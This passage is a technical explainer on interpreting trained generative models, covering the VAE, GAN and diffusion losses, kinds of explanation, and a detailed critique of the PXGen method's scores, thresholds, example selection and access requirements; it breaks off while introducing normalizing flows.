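# Explaining generative models after training: how a model sorts its training data and which concepts it has learned

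## Generative models, and what it means to explain one after training

A generative model is a computer program that learns from examples, such as photographs or sentences, and produces new ones that resemble them. Almost all current generative models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step to lower a loss, which measures how badly the network does on its examples. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) surveys five families of generative model: autoregressive models, variational autoencoders, normalizing flows, generative adversarial networks and diffusion models. Most large language models are autoregressive, meaning that they produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, with each token depending on the text before it.

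People learn almost nothing from reading a trained model's parameters. Researchers therefore explain the model indirectly, by running chosen examples through it, comparing its outputs with known images or texts, tracing outputs back to the training data, or examining the numbers the network computes internally. The model's design determines which of these methods they can use.

### The variational autoencoder

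*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that train together. The encoder takes an image x and outputs two short lists of numbers, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. These describe a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over possible latent codes, the short lists of numbers the model uses to represent the image. The model draws one code z from this distribution by sampling random noise ε and computing z = μ + σε for each coordinate. The decoder then turns z back into an image. Because the noise comes from outside the network, z varies smoothly with μ and σ, so training can adjust the encoder despite the random draw.

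To generate a new image, one leaves the encoder out, draws a code from the standard normal distribution N(0, I), in which every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, and decodes it. This works only if the codes of the training images lie roughly where N(0, I) places them. The loss for one image therefore has two terms:

$$L(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}\left[-\log p(x|z)\right] + D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,N(0,I)\right)$$

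Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes, and p(x|z) is the probability the decoder assigns to the original image, given the code. The first term is the reconstruction error. If the decoder's output is Gaussian with a fixed spread, it equals the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, up to constants. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q(z|x) from N(0, I).

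The divergence is the average, over codes drawn from the encoder's cloud, of log q(z|x) minus the log of the density of N(0, I) at the same code. Kingma and Welling work out both averages exactly. For a code of J numbers, the average of log q(z|x) is −(J/2) log 2π − ½ Σ(1 + log σ²), and the average log density under N(0, I) is −(J/2) log 2π − ½ Σ(μ² + σ²). The constants cancel when one subtracts, which leaves half the sum of mean squared plus variance, minus one, minus log variance:

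$$D_{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right)$$

Muñoz and Ramele (2026), in *KL Divergence Between Gaussians*, derive the same formula from the general case of two Gaussians and list the divergence's properties. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It is not a true distance, because swapping the two distributions generally changes its value. A coordinate with mean 2 and variance 1 adds 2 to the total. A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 adds about 1.8, even though its mean matches that of N(0, I). A large divergence can therefore come from a code in an unusual place or from a code with a very narrow spread.

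The two terms of the loss conflict. If the encoder output N(0, I) for every image, the divergence would be zero, but the codes would carry no information and the decoder could not reconstruct the images. Low reconstruction error calls for narrow distributions that are well separated for different images. A trained VAE balances the two terms, and the balance can differ from image to image.

Kingma and Welling write the loss with the opposite sign, as a lower bound on the log-probability of the image under the model. The gap between the bound and the true value is the divergence between the encoder's distribution over codes and the exact distribution of codes that could have produced the image, which cannot be calculated for networks of this kind. A low loss therefore guarantees a high probability, but a high loss may mean either that the image is improbable under the model or that the encoder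 approximates the exact distribution poorly for that image.

### Adversarial networks and diffusion models

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proposed the generative adversarial network (GAN), which also consists of two networks, but they compete. The generator G turns random noise z, the latent code, into an image, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image came from the training data and not from the generator. The overview *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) uses the common comparison with an art forger and an art expert. Training adjusts D to increase E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))] and G to decrease it, where x is a real image. A GAN has no encoder to map images to latent codes, so finding the code for a photograph requires a search or an additional network. The discriminator is not very useful for scoring examples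 either, because Goodfellow and colleagues show that at the theoretical optimum it outputs ½ for every image.

Diffusion models start from noise and remove it in many small steps. In the version of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, a fixed procedure with nothing to learn first mixes a training image x₀ with Gaussian noise ε. At step t the mixture is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

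where ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over 1,000 steps, so that the last mixture is almost pure noise. The network receives the mixture and the step number and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction:

$$L_{simple} = \mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\left[\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right\|^2\right]$$

Each training round uses a random image, a random step and fresh noise, and adjusts the parameters to reduce this error. To generate an image, the procedure starts with pure noise. It then subtracts a scaled part of the predicted noise and adds a little new noise, repeating this down to the first step.

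This loss is a reweighted form of a bound on the image's log-probability. Denoising error is therefore related to probability under the model, but ranking images by one need not give the same order as ranking them by the other. Ho and colleagues compared training on the simplified loss with training on the bound itself, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The simplified loss gave far better pictures, with a Fréchet inception distance (a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, where lower is better) of 3.17 against 13.51. The exact bound gave slightly better probabilities, at 3.70 bits per dimension against 3.75.

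A basic diffusion model has no short code for an image either, because its intermediate states are as large as the image. Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image system, partly changes this. It first compresses the image with an autoencoder, then adds and removes noise in the compressed space (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026).

Conditioning adds control over what the model draws. The denoising network receives a further input c, which may be a class label such as "truck" or a text prompt, and its prediction becomes ε_θ(xₜ, t, c). For text, a separate encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and cross-attention layers combine these with the image's features at every denoising step. Training then requires images paired with labels or captions, and the denoising error for a given image depends on the label or caption supplied with it.

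### What kinds of explanation there are

A post-hoc explanation is made after a model has been trained and doesn't change that training. A built-in explanation comes from a model designed so that people can follow it. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, give small decision trees as an example of such a design and deep neural networks as the case that calls for post-hoc methods. Larger models can also have built-in explanations. Bernold, Vandenhirtz and Bizeul (2025), in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, built a text-to-image model from special modules that give insight into how well the image matches the prompt. But the designer has to choose this approach before training, so it doesn't help with a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

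Papers differ on whether a post-hoc method can use information from training. *PXGen* (Huang, Weng and Yang, 2025), which presents a method for sorting examples by how a model encodes and reproduces them, calls a method post-hoc only if it needs no access to the training phase. Yeh and colleagues also include methods that trace an output to individual training examples, some of which rely on how the parameters changed during training. The broader definition is more useful for comparing methods, as long as one states separately what access each method requires.

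Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across its inputs. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) illustrates the local kind with a loan application that the bank's system would have approved if the applicant had asked for $16,000 less. For an image generator, a local explanation would cover why one portrait has a hat, and a global one would cover which sorts of hat the model can draw.

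An explanation must also point at something. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish three targets, each with its own set of scores for a given output:

- Parts of the input. Each pixel or word receives a score for its effect on the output. The plainest test covers a patch of an image with a grey square and measures how the output changes.
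- Training examples. Each example receives a score for its effect on the trained model. The plainest test removes one example, trains again and compares, which for n examples means n further training runs.
- Internal components. Each neuron, layer or larger subnetwork receives a score for its contribution. The plainest test alters the component while the model runs.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the methods for all three share the same techniques. Each method perturbs something, uses gradients (the rates at which the output changes with small changes elsewhere), or fits a simple linear model to the complicated one. The calculations are similar, but their answers serve different purposes, since knowing which word of a prompt produced a hat does not reveal which photographs the model learned to draw hats from.

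A component of a model, such as a single neuron, isn't necessarily a concept, because it may not respond to anything a person could name. Yeh and colleagues define a concept loosely as a vector that represents the model's internal activity on inputs that have something in common. For example, *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) breaks the activity inside the image generation model FLUX into separate features, illustrates each with the examples that activate it most, and then uses features to steer new images.

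Yeh and colleagues argue that weights on pixels are often too low-level for people, who think in concepts. In their experiment, image classifiers were given pictures with a caption printed at the bottom. Some models relied on the caption and others on the pictured object, and fifty crowdworkers judged which of the two a model relied on. When shown maps of important pixels, 52% judged correctly, compared with almost all when shown scores for the concepts "caption" and "object". The result supports using concepts, but the comparison favored them because the researchers had chosen in advance exactly the two concepts that participants had to decide between.

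*Input attribution* is the usual name for methods that score how much each part of an input, such as each word in a prompt, contributed to one output. A *model-centred* explanation uses examples or internal concepts to describe what the model has learned. This term is broader than Goethals and colleagues' "model-centric", which covers only methods that look at a model's internals.

### Why generative models are harder to explain than classifiers

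A classifier returns one label, so an explanation has only that label to account for. In *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, an early survey of the field, Schneider (2024) compares classifiers and generative models by how much information they output. A yes-or-no classifier outputs one bit, and even a classifier with very many classes outputs at most a few dozen, while a generated text or image contains thousands to millions of bits. Every aspect of that output, such as the tone of a text or the background of a picture, is in effect a separate decision, and nobody could take in the reasons for all of them.

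Randomness makes generative models even harder to explain. Many methods for classifiers look for a change in the input that changes the output, but a generative model can give different outputs for the same input. Goethals and colleagues point out that the output might therefore change just because the system was run again. They propose attaching a classifier to the output, for instance one that detects toxic language, and asking how a change in the prompt alters the probability of a toxic answer. This restores a single quantity to explain, but it assumes, as they acknowledge, that an adequate classifier for the characteristic exists. Model-centred methods can use quantities from the model itself. For example, a VAE gives a reconstruction error and a divergence for any image, without needing a label.

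It is also hard to check whether an explanation is correct. Researchers who study classifiers have labelled data and standard measures such as accuracy. Schneider notes that for many generative tasks such benchmarks do not exist and are hard to create, and that because the outputs are hard to score, so are the explanations. Companies that sell generative models also mostly withhold the internals and the training data. Without these, outside researchers cannot trace an output to training examples or to concepts inside the network, but they can still vary the prompt and observe how the output changes.

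More recent work reaches similar conclusions, with some signs of progress. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) rates generative models at 2 out of 5 for interpretability, and singles out VAEs as partly understandable because their latent space is structured. *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (2026) judges current explanation methods profoundly immature, though as a synthesis of earlier reviews it is bound to lag behind the newest techniques. *DreamReader* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty with text-to-image systems to their having several stages (text encoder, repeated denoising, decoder, guidance), which researchers tend to study one at a time. The DreamReader toolkit offers methods for the separate stages through one interface.

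In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) train a system to answer free-form questions about the activity inside a diffusion model. The system can describe the content of the final image from early denoising steps, when the picture is still mostly noise. Its answers are easy to read, but they are generated text, so their faithfulness (the degree to which they match what the diffusion model does) needs a separate test. Yamamoto and colleagues partly test this by using the system to steer images towards chosen attributes.

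## PXGen: sorting examples by how the model encodes and reproduces them

PXGen explains a trained generative model by running chosen images through it, which Huang and colleagues call anchors. It records how the model encodes each anchor and how closely the model reproduces it. It then sorts the anchors into groups and gives the user a few examples from a group to look at. The examples show which kinds of image the model handles well or badly, but they do not explain any single output.

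The method has three phases. In the preparation phase, the user chooses the model, the anchors and the scores to compute. In the analysis phase, the user computes the scores, sets a threshold for each and sorts the anchors into groups. In the discovery phase, an algorithm picks a small number of anchors to display.

### Preparation: the model, the anchors and the scores

Huang and colleagues write that the anchors are "not limited to the training data", and users choose them according to what they want to know. To study how a face generator handles older people, a user would collect photographs of older people, and some of younger people for comparison. A user who wants to know which training images the model reproduces best would use the training images themselves. PXGen gives no information about kinds of image missing from the anchor set.

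PXGen gives each anchor at least two scores, an intrinsic one based on its latent code and an extrinsic one that compares the anchor with the model's output. For a VAE, the intrinsic score can be the divergence of the encoder's distribution from N(0, I), and the extrinsic score can be the mean squared error of the reconstruction. These correspond to the two terms summed in the VAE's training loss. PXGen keeps them separate so that a user can see when an image does well on one and badly on the other.

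An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the encoder gives an image a code of two numbers, with means 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. The formula squares the means, so the minus sign makes no difference and both numbers contribute the same amount:

$$D_{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\left[(1 + 0.25 - 1 - \log 0.25) + (1 + 0.25 - 1 - \log 0.25)\right] = 0.25 + 1.39 = 1.64$$

Suppose also that the image has only four pixels, with brightness 0, 1, 1 and 0, and that the decoder returns 0.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.01, 0.09 and 0.01, and their mean is 0.03. The anchor's scores are therefore 1.64 and 0.03.

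Users can replace these scores or add others. Each additional score doubles the number of possible groups, because an anchor can fall on either side of that score's threshold. Two scores give four groups and five would give 32, many of which would probably be empty or hard to interpret.

### Analysis: thresholds and four groups

A divergence of 1.64 means little without something to compare it with. Huang and colleagues take the comparison from the model's own samples. For a VAE the procedure is as follows:

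1. Draw random codes from N(0, I) and decode them, which gives a batch of generated images.
2. Run the generated images through the encoder and decoder and compute both scores for each.
3. Note the largest divergence and the largest error in the batch.
4. Repeat this for several batches, then average the largest divergences and, separately, the largest errors.

The two averages are the thresholds. For example, if three hypothetical batches had largest divergences of 3.7, 4.1 and 4.2, and largest errors of 0.055, 0.060 and 0.065, the thresholds would be 4.0 and 0.06. An anchor below a threshold scores better on that measure than the worst image in a typical batch of the model's own images.

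PXGen's word for a score on the good side of its threshold is affinity. The term runs opposite to the numbers, since high affinity means a low divergence or a low error. With the thresholds above, four invented anchors fall into four different groups:

| Anchor | Divergence | Error | Intrinsic affinity | Extrinsic affinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.64 | 0.03 | high | high |
| B | 2.1 | 0.11 | high | low |
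| C | 7.5 | 0.02 | low | high |
| D | 9.0 | 0.12 | low | low |

Anchors A and D are simple because their two scores agree. Anchor B belongs to the group that Huang and colleagues call "model delusion". Its code resembles the codes from which the model generates images, but the decoder does not reproduce the original image. For example, a model trained only on zeros might give a handwritten six a typical code for a zero and then decode it as a zero.

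Anchor C is in the group named "aligned conception". The decoder reproduces the image well, so output and anchor are aligned, but the code differs strongly from N(0, I). If the divergence is large because the means lie far from zero, the model can rebuild the image but would seldom generate anything like it, since random draws from N(0, I) rarely land there. The name is easy to misread because "aligned" would also suit anchor A, where both scores are good. Both names are also interpretations of a pair of scores, which may or may not support them.

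PXGen's thresholds depend on batch size because they are based on the largest score in a batch of generated images. With n images in the batch, the chance that one more generated image exceeds that score is 1/(n + 1), or about 1% for a batch of 100 and 0.1% for a batch of 1,000. Larger batches therefore give higher thresholds and put more anchors in the high-affinity groups. Averaging over several batches makes the threshold steadier but does not remove this dependence.

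The effect can be large enough to change an anchor's group. If the divergences of generated images follow an exponential distribution, in which high values become steadily rarer, the expected maximum of n draws is the mean multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. This sum is 5.19 for 100 images and 9.79 for 10,000. A threshold of 4.0 from batches of 100 would therefore become 7.55 with batches of 10,000. Anchor C, with a divergence of 7.5, would move from "aligned conception" into the group with high affinity on both scores, even though neither the model nor the anchor had changed. The shift would be smaller for a distribution with fewer extreme values, but comparisons of two models with PXGen should still use the same batch size for both.

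A single odd sample can also raise a threshold, because only the worst image in each batch counts. A percentile, such as the value that 95% of generated images fall below, would depend much less on batch size and odd samples. The user would then choose explicitly what share of the model's own images to count as atypical.

The two maxima are taken separately, so they may come from different images. For example, one generated image may have a divergence of 4.0 and a small error, while another has an error of 0.06 and a small divergence. An anchor with a divergence of 3.9 and an error of 0.059 would then count as high affinity on both measures, even if the model never generates an image with both scores that high.

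### Discovery: choosing a few examples to show

A group may contain thousands of anchors, too many for anyone to inspect, so Huang and colleagues choose k examples from it using two standard selection problems, k-center and k-dispersion. Their demonstrations use k = 10.

The k-center problem asks for a set S of k points such that every point in the group X has a chosen point nearby. It minimizes the largest distance from any point to its nearest chosen point:

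$$\min_{S \subseteq X,\ |S|=k}\ \max_{x \in X}\ \min_{s \in S}\ d(x,s)$$

The k-dispersion problem asks for k points that lie far apart. In its max-min form, it maximizes the smallest distance between any two chosen points:

$$\max_{S \subseteq X,\ |S|=k}\ \min_{s \neq s' \in S}\ d(s,s')$$

If we choose two examples from five points on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10, k-center can pick 1 and 9, which leaves every point within a distance of 1 from an example (1 and 10 do equally well). k-dispersion picks the two ends, 0 and 10. These cover the points less well, because the point at 2 is a distance of 2 from its nearest example. In a group of anchors, k-center tends to show typical members of each cluster, while k-dispersion tends to show the extremes.

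K-center is still sensitive to outliers. If we add a sixth point at 30 and again choose two examples, the best k-center choice is now 2 and 30. This covers the other five points badly, but without an example at 30, the outlier would be even farther from its nearest example. With three examples, k-center can choose 1, 9 and 30, and every point is again within 1 of an example. Neither problem accounts for how many points are in each cluster. A cluster of 3,000 similar images and one peculiar image may each receive one example, so the displayed anchors show the variety in a group but not how common each kind is.

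K-center and k-dispersion, which the abstract calls "tractable algorithms", are strictly problems, and solving them exactly is slow in general. For example, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 anchors from 1,000 points. The simplest fast approximation starts with any point and repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already chosen. For any ordinary distance, its result is at most twice the best possible value for k-center and at least half the best possible for k-dispersion. In the five-point example, starting at 0 gives 0 and 10, which is optimal for k-dispersion but exactly twice the best value for k-center. Starting at 1 gives 1 and 10, which is optimal for k-center and slightly worse for k-dispersion.

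All of this requires a distance between anchors, and Huang and colleagues do not state which they used. They describe the selection as working on each anchor's "feature values", which suggests a distance between pairs of scores, but the two scores have very different scales. With the raw numbers from the table, anchors A and B are 0.47 apart and anchors A and C are 5.86 apart, so B looks about twelve times closer to A than C does, although B's error is almost four times as large as A's. Dividing each score by its threshold first makes the distances nearly equal, at 1.34 and 1.47. The choice of scale can therefore affect which images a person sees.

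### The two demonstrations

In the first demonstration, Huang and colleagues trained a VAE on 4,000 images of handwritten zeros. As anchors they used about 2,000 other zeros and about 54,000 images of the digits one to nine. The training images and anchors total about 60,000, the size of the standard training set of MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits. Most of the unused zeros should have high affinity on both scores, and most other digits should not. Any other digit with high affinity on both is interesting because the model encodes and rebuilds it well without having trained on that digit.

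None of these anchors was a training image, so the main demonstration sorts new images by how a model trained on zeros handles them. PXGen can also be applied to training images, as Huang and colleagues do in a later experiment on removing them. Including the 4,000 training zeros in the main demonstration would have allowed a useful comparison with the 2,000 unused zeros. If the two sets had clearly different scores, the scores would partly reflect whether an image was in the training data, not only whether it was a zero.

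For two of their figures, Huang and colleagues selected the anchors with the lowest 5% of a score instead of applying the thresholds. A threshold may admit most of the anchors or none, depending on how the model handles them, while a 5% cut always admits 5%, even for a model that handles every anchor badly. If the cut is taken over all 56,000 anchors, it selects 2,800 images, but only about 2,000 of the anchors are zeros. At least 800 of the selected images would be other digits even if every zero scored lower than every other digit, so their presence is not evidence that the model confuses them with zeros.

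The second demonstration used Soft-IntroVAE, which Tal Daniel and Aviv Tamar proposed in 2021. It trains the encoder and decoder of a VAE against each other, as in an adversarial network, but without a separate discriminator. The encoder learns to give real images a low loss and generated images a high one, while the decoder learns to generate images that the encoder will give a low loss. Its images are usually sharper than those of an ordinary VAE. Huang and colleagues trained the model on 5,000 images of cars and used 300 test images from each class in the data set as anchors.

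This design makes PXGen's thresholds harder to interpret. The thresholds come from the scores of generated images, and a Soft-IntroVAE's encoder, unlike an ordinary VAE's, is trained to make those scores worse. If training reaches a perfect balance, generated images match real ones and the problem disappears. Otherwise, generated images tend to have larger divergences or errors than real cars, which raises the thresholds and lets more anchors count as high affinity.

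Both models learned from a single class, which makes the results easy to check by eye because a person can see whether an anchor is a zero or a car. With a model trained on many kinds of image, a user would have no such simple expectation and would have to decide what it means when, for example, a photograph of a bridge has high affinity on both scores.

### How much access PXGen needs

Huang and colleagues describe PXGen as a black-box method, which ordinarily means one that uses only a model's inputs and final outputs. But PXGen's divergence needs the means and standard deviations that the encoder computes, which a VAE normally passes to the decoder and does not show to the user. For a VAE, "grey-box" is a more fitting term. It appears in research on membership inference, which tries to determine whether an image was in a model's training data. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling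 Impact of Frequency Components on Membership Inference Attacks for Diffusion Models*, use it for access to a model's intermediate outputs without its parameters.

What a user can compute depends on the access available:

- With only the ability to request new images, a user cannot score a chosen anchor at all.
- With the ability to submit an image and receive the reconstruction, a user can compute the squared error, and can find its threshold by submitting generated images.
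- With the encoder's means and standard deviations as well, a user can compute both scores and form all four groups.

PXGen does not need the model's parameters, gradients or training records, so the claim is partly right. A company could let an outside auditor use PXGen without sharing the model or the training data, but it would have to build an interface that returns the encoder's outputs, which commercial image generators do not usually offer.

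Huang and colleagues say that PXGen runs quickly, which is plausible for a VAE. Each anchor needs one pass through the encoder and one through the decoder, so the demonstration with digits needed about 56,000 such passes through small networks, plus those for the thresholds. They also call PXGen the first work of its kind. That claim depends on their narrow definition of post-hoc, because earlier methods explained VAEs through training examples but used information saved during training.

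The access and speed claims are harder to extend to other generative models. A GAN lacks an encoder, so an anchor's latent code has to be found by a search, which may take hundreds of passes and may end at different codes depending on where it starts. The score would then depend on the search as well as the generator.

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion contain an autoencoder, but PXGen's two scores would describe only that part of the system. *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025) explains that developers train the autoencoder first, then train a separate model, with its own loss, to generate the compressed images. A good autoencoder can reproduce a photograph of almost anything, including things the second model has never learned to generate, so a low error would be little evidence that the system can generate similar images. The divergence would also be a poor guide to what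 the system generates. New codes come from the second model and not directly from N(0, I), so the system may often generate codes that are far from N(0, I).

### Scoring one image with the Fréchet Inception Distance

In setting up the demonstrations, Huang and colleagues also use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) as an extrinsic score for anchors. FID, a standard measure of image generators, compares two sets of images, but they do not explain how they obtain a value for one anchor.

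To calculate FID, one first runs every image through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and keeps 2,048 numbers from one of its last layers. These numbers describe the image's content better than raw pixels do. One then computes the mean m and the covariance matrix Σ (which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together) for each set of images. The distance between the sets is

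$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m_1 - m_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If each image had only one number instead of 2,048, this would reduce to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Two sets with means 0 and 1 and standard deviations 1 and 2 would have an FID of 1 + 1 = 2.

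Researchers normally report one FID for a model on a data set, calculated from thousands of images, so the figure doesn't describe any particular image. Lei's *There Is No VAE*, for instance, reports an FID of 1.58 for a diffusion model on photographs of 256 by 256 pixels and 2.35 at 512 by 512. Huang and colleagues also use FID to compare sets of images in their removal experiment.

A single image has no spread, so its covariance matrix is zero. One can still apply the formula in at least two ways, which measure different things. The first is to compare the anchor with its own reconstruction. Both covariance matrices are then zero, so only the squared distance between the two lists of 2,048 numbers remains. This is a reasonable extrinsic score, similar to the perceptual losses that *Generative modelling in latent space* describes, which compare images through the features of another trained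 network.

The user could instead compare the anchor with a large set of generated images. The formula then gives the squared distance between the anchor's numbers and the set's mean, plus Tr(Σ) for the generated set. Tr(Σ) is the same for every anchor, so the ranking depends only on how close each anchor is to the set's mean. An unusual car that the model reproduces perfectly would do well when compared with its reconstruction but badly when compared with the generated set, so its group could depend on which comparison the user chose.

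### Earlier and later versions

The work of Huang and colleagues began as Yen-Lung Huang's master's thesis at National Central University, which has the same title and which his adviser, Hao-Tsung Yang, approved in July 2024. Its table of contents lists a chapter on Soft-IntroVAE and a test called "Investigating Authorship" that the paper leaves out. The university library will keep the full text closed until 31 July 2027. In the English abstract, Huang promises "no additional access requirement", but the Chinese abstract says only that users need not intervene in the model's training, which describes the method more accurately.

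Huang and colleagues submitted the paper to a public preprint server on 21 January 2025. In November 2025, its listing still showed only the original version, with no journal reference or link to code. Without code, anyone repeating the demonstrations must guess which distance was used to select examples and how to calculate FID for one anchor.

Ming-Hsi Weng, PXGen's second author, extended the approach to diffusion models in his master's thesis, *An Interpretable Measurement of Membership Inference in Diffusion Model* (2025). He keeps the anchors and the division into intrinsic and extrinsic measures but replaces the divergence. A basic diffusion model has no short latent code, so he records the activity at the bottleneck of the denoising network (its narrowest layer) at every denoising step. This gives each anchor a trajectory, a sequence of internal states from noisy to clean. He then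 compares the anchor's trajectory with those of images the model generates, both inside the network and in the output. A small distance indicates that the model is familiar with the anchor, and Weng uses this familiarity to infer the influence of training data without access to the original training set.

The extension lets PXGen work on models without an encoder, but it needs more access to the model and more computation. The user must read activity from inside the denoising network, and with 1,000 steps, each anchor requires up to 1,000 passes through it. Weng also applies the method to consistency models, which can generate an image in one step. The English abstract lists CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as the data sets for the main tests, but the Chinese abstract lists LSUN-bedroom and ImageNet.

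## What a model's own scores measure, and when they mislead

Huang and colleagues describe PXGen's intrinsic score as "concept recognition from the model's perspective". They read the extrinsic score in a similar way: a low reconstruction error means that the model "knows" how to generate similar pictures. Their argument rests on three premises:

1. The model itself computes the score.
2. A good score means that the example is familiar to the model, that is, similar to what it learned from.
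3. Familiarity shows which concept the model has learned.

The model computes only part of each score. For the divergence, the encoder supplies the means and standard deviations, but the model's designer chose to compare them with N(0, I). For the squared error, the model supplies the reconstruction, and the user decides to count every pixel equally. FID also depends on what the Inception network learned. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) likewise distinguishes a trained network from a probability score that someone computes from it. A ranking of images therefore depends on both the network and the formula used to compute the score.

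### The divergence measures information

A code distribution identical to N(0, I) has a divergence of zero but carries no information about the image. PXGen would give the best possible intrinsic score to any image the encoder mapped to this distribution, whether it was a zero, a six or a blank page.

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, call the average divergence over the data the rate, and show that when it is zero the codes are independent of the images. To illustrate this, they generated artificial data from a hidden variable with two values, plus noise. Each observation carried 0.5 nats of information about the variable (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A VAE trained with the usual loss matched the distribution of the data, but its rate was only 0.0002 nats and its codes for the two values were completely mixed. When they trained the same model with a target rate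 of 0.5 nats, its rate was 0.4999 and its codes formed two clusters, one for each value.

The decoder in this experiment was flexible enough to model the data without any code, which a small VAE's decoder usually is not. But the problem, called posterior collapse, can also affect only some coordinates of a code, and *λ-VAE* (2026) notes that researchers often measure it coordinate by coordinate.

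For a single image, *Metabolic cost of information processing in Poisson variational autoencoders* (2026) describes the divergence as a coding cost, the amount of information about the input that the code carries beyond the standard distribution. For the average over the training data, *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* (2019) uses a formula by Hoffman and Johnson that splits the divergence in two:

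$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,N(0,I)\right) = I(X;Z) + D_{KL}\left(q(z)\,\|\,N(0,I)\right)$$

Here q(z) is the distribution of all the training images' codes taken together. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much a code reveals about which image it came from. The last term measures how far q(z) differs from N(0, I), and is the only term that reflects whether the training codes lie where the model draws new ones.

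For example, suppose each code is a single number, the encoder gives every training image a standard deviation of 0.1, and the means follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.99. Because 0.99 + 0.01 = 1, all the codes together follow N(0, 1) exactly, and the last term is zero. The average divergence is still ½(0.99 + 0.01 − 1 − log 0.01) = 2.30 nats, all of it information about the images. No training image can score below 1.81, the value for a mean of 0. An anchor with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.4 would score 0.50, lower than any training image, yet PXGen would count it as high affinity because its threshold excludes only high values. Huang and colleagues do not discuss this, but the formula implies that a well-encoded training image normally scores above zero and that an unusually low score can be a warning.

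It also suggests another reading of "model delusion". Huang and colleagues found that, among the anchors with the lowest 5% of divergences, those with the largest errors were reconstructed as images that looked like zeros. They conclude that the model wrongly believes it understands these anchors, but the encoder may have passed on so little about them that the decoder produced an arbitrary zero. One could test this by drawing several codes from the encoder's distribution for one anchor and decoding them all. Different zeros would indicate that the code carried little information, while the same zero each time would indicate that the encoder had assigned the anchor a definite place.

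### Reconstruction error and the handwritten "1"

The model that Huang and colleagues trained only on images of 0 also redraws images of 1 accurately. They interpret this as "some agreement of the concept" between the two digits. A simpler explanation is that a 1 has few bright pixels, which makes it easy to redraw.

An image in MNIST has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Suppose a thin "1" has 40 white pixels and an "8" has 150. A decoder that always returned a black picture would have an error of 40/784 = 0.051 on the "1" and 150/784 = 0.191 on the "8". With the invented threshold of 0.06 from the earlier example, a black picture would count as a good reconstruction of the "1". Huang and colleagues' model does better, since their figure shows ones reconstructed as ones. But a ranking by squared error still favours digits with few white pixels, and Huang and colleagues used such a ranking to choose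 the images for this figure.

Comparing the errors on anchors with similar numbers of lit pixels would settle the question. The test could use ones, sevens and other digits with, say, 40 to 50 lit pixels each, plus artificial images with the same number of lit pixels in random short strokes. If the ones lost their advantage, the amount of ink would explain the result. If they kept it, their shape would matter, though perhaps only because the sides of a narrow zero are almost straight vertical lines. A second VAE, trained on another digit, would show whether training on zeros in particular helps with ones. Huang and colleagues report no control of this kind.

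VAEs can also reproduce images unlike their training data. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, trained one VAE on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, and another on CIFAR-10. The first reconstructed handwritten digits surprisingly well, and the second did the same with photographs of house numbers. Earlier methods for detecting anomalies had relied on VAEs reconstructing such images poorly. A low reconstruction error may therefore mean only that the decoder can combine many kinds of edges and strokes.

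### Higher probability for unfamiliar images

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that even a VAE's full training loss, which bounds the image's log-probability, is often no better for images like the training data than for other images. They found the same problem in two other families of model.

Their main tests used Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a code of the same size, so one can calculate the image's probability density exactly:

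$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term is the density of the code under a simple distribution such as N(0, I). The second, the volume term, corrects for how much the network stretches or compresses space around the image. Researchers usually report the result in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-density divided by the number of values in the image, so lower figures mean higher density.

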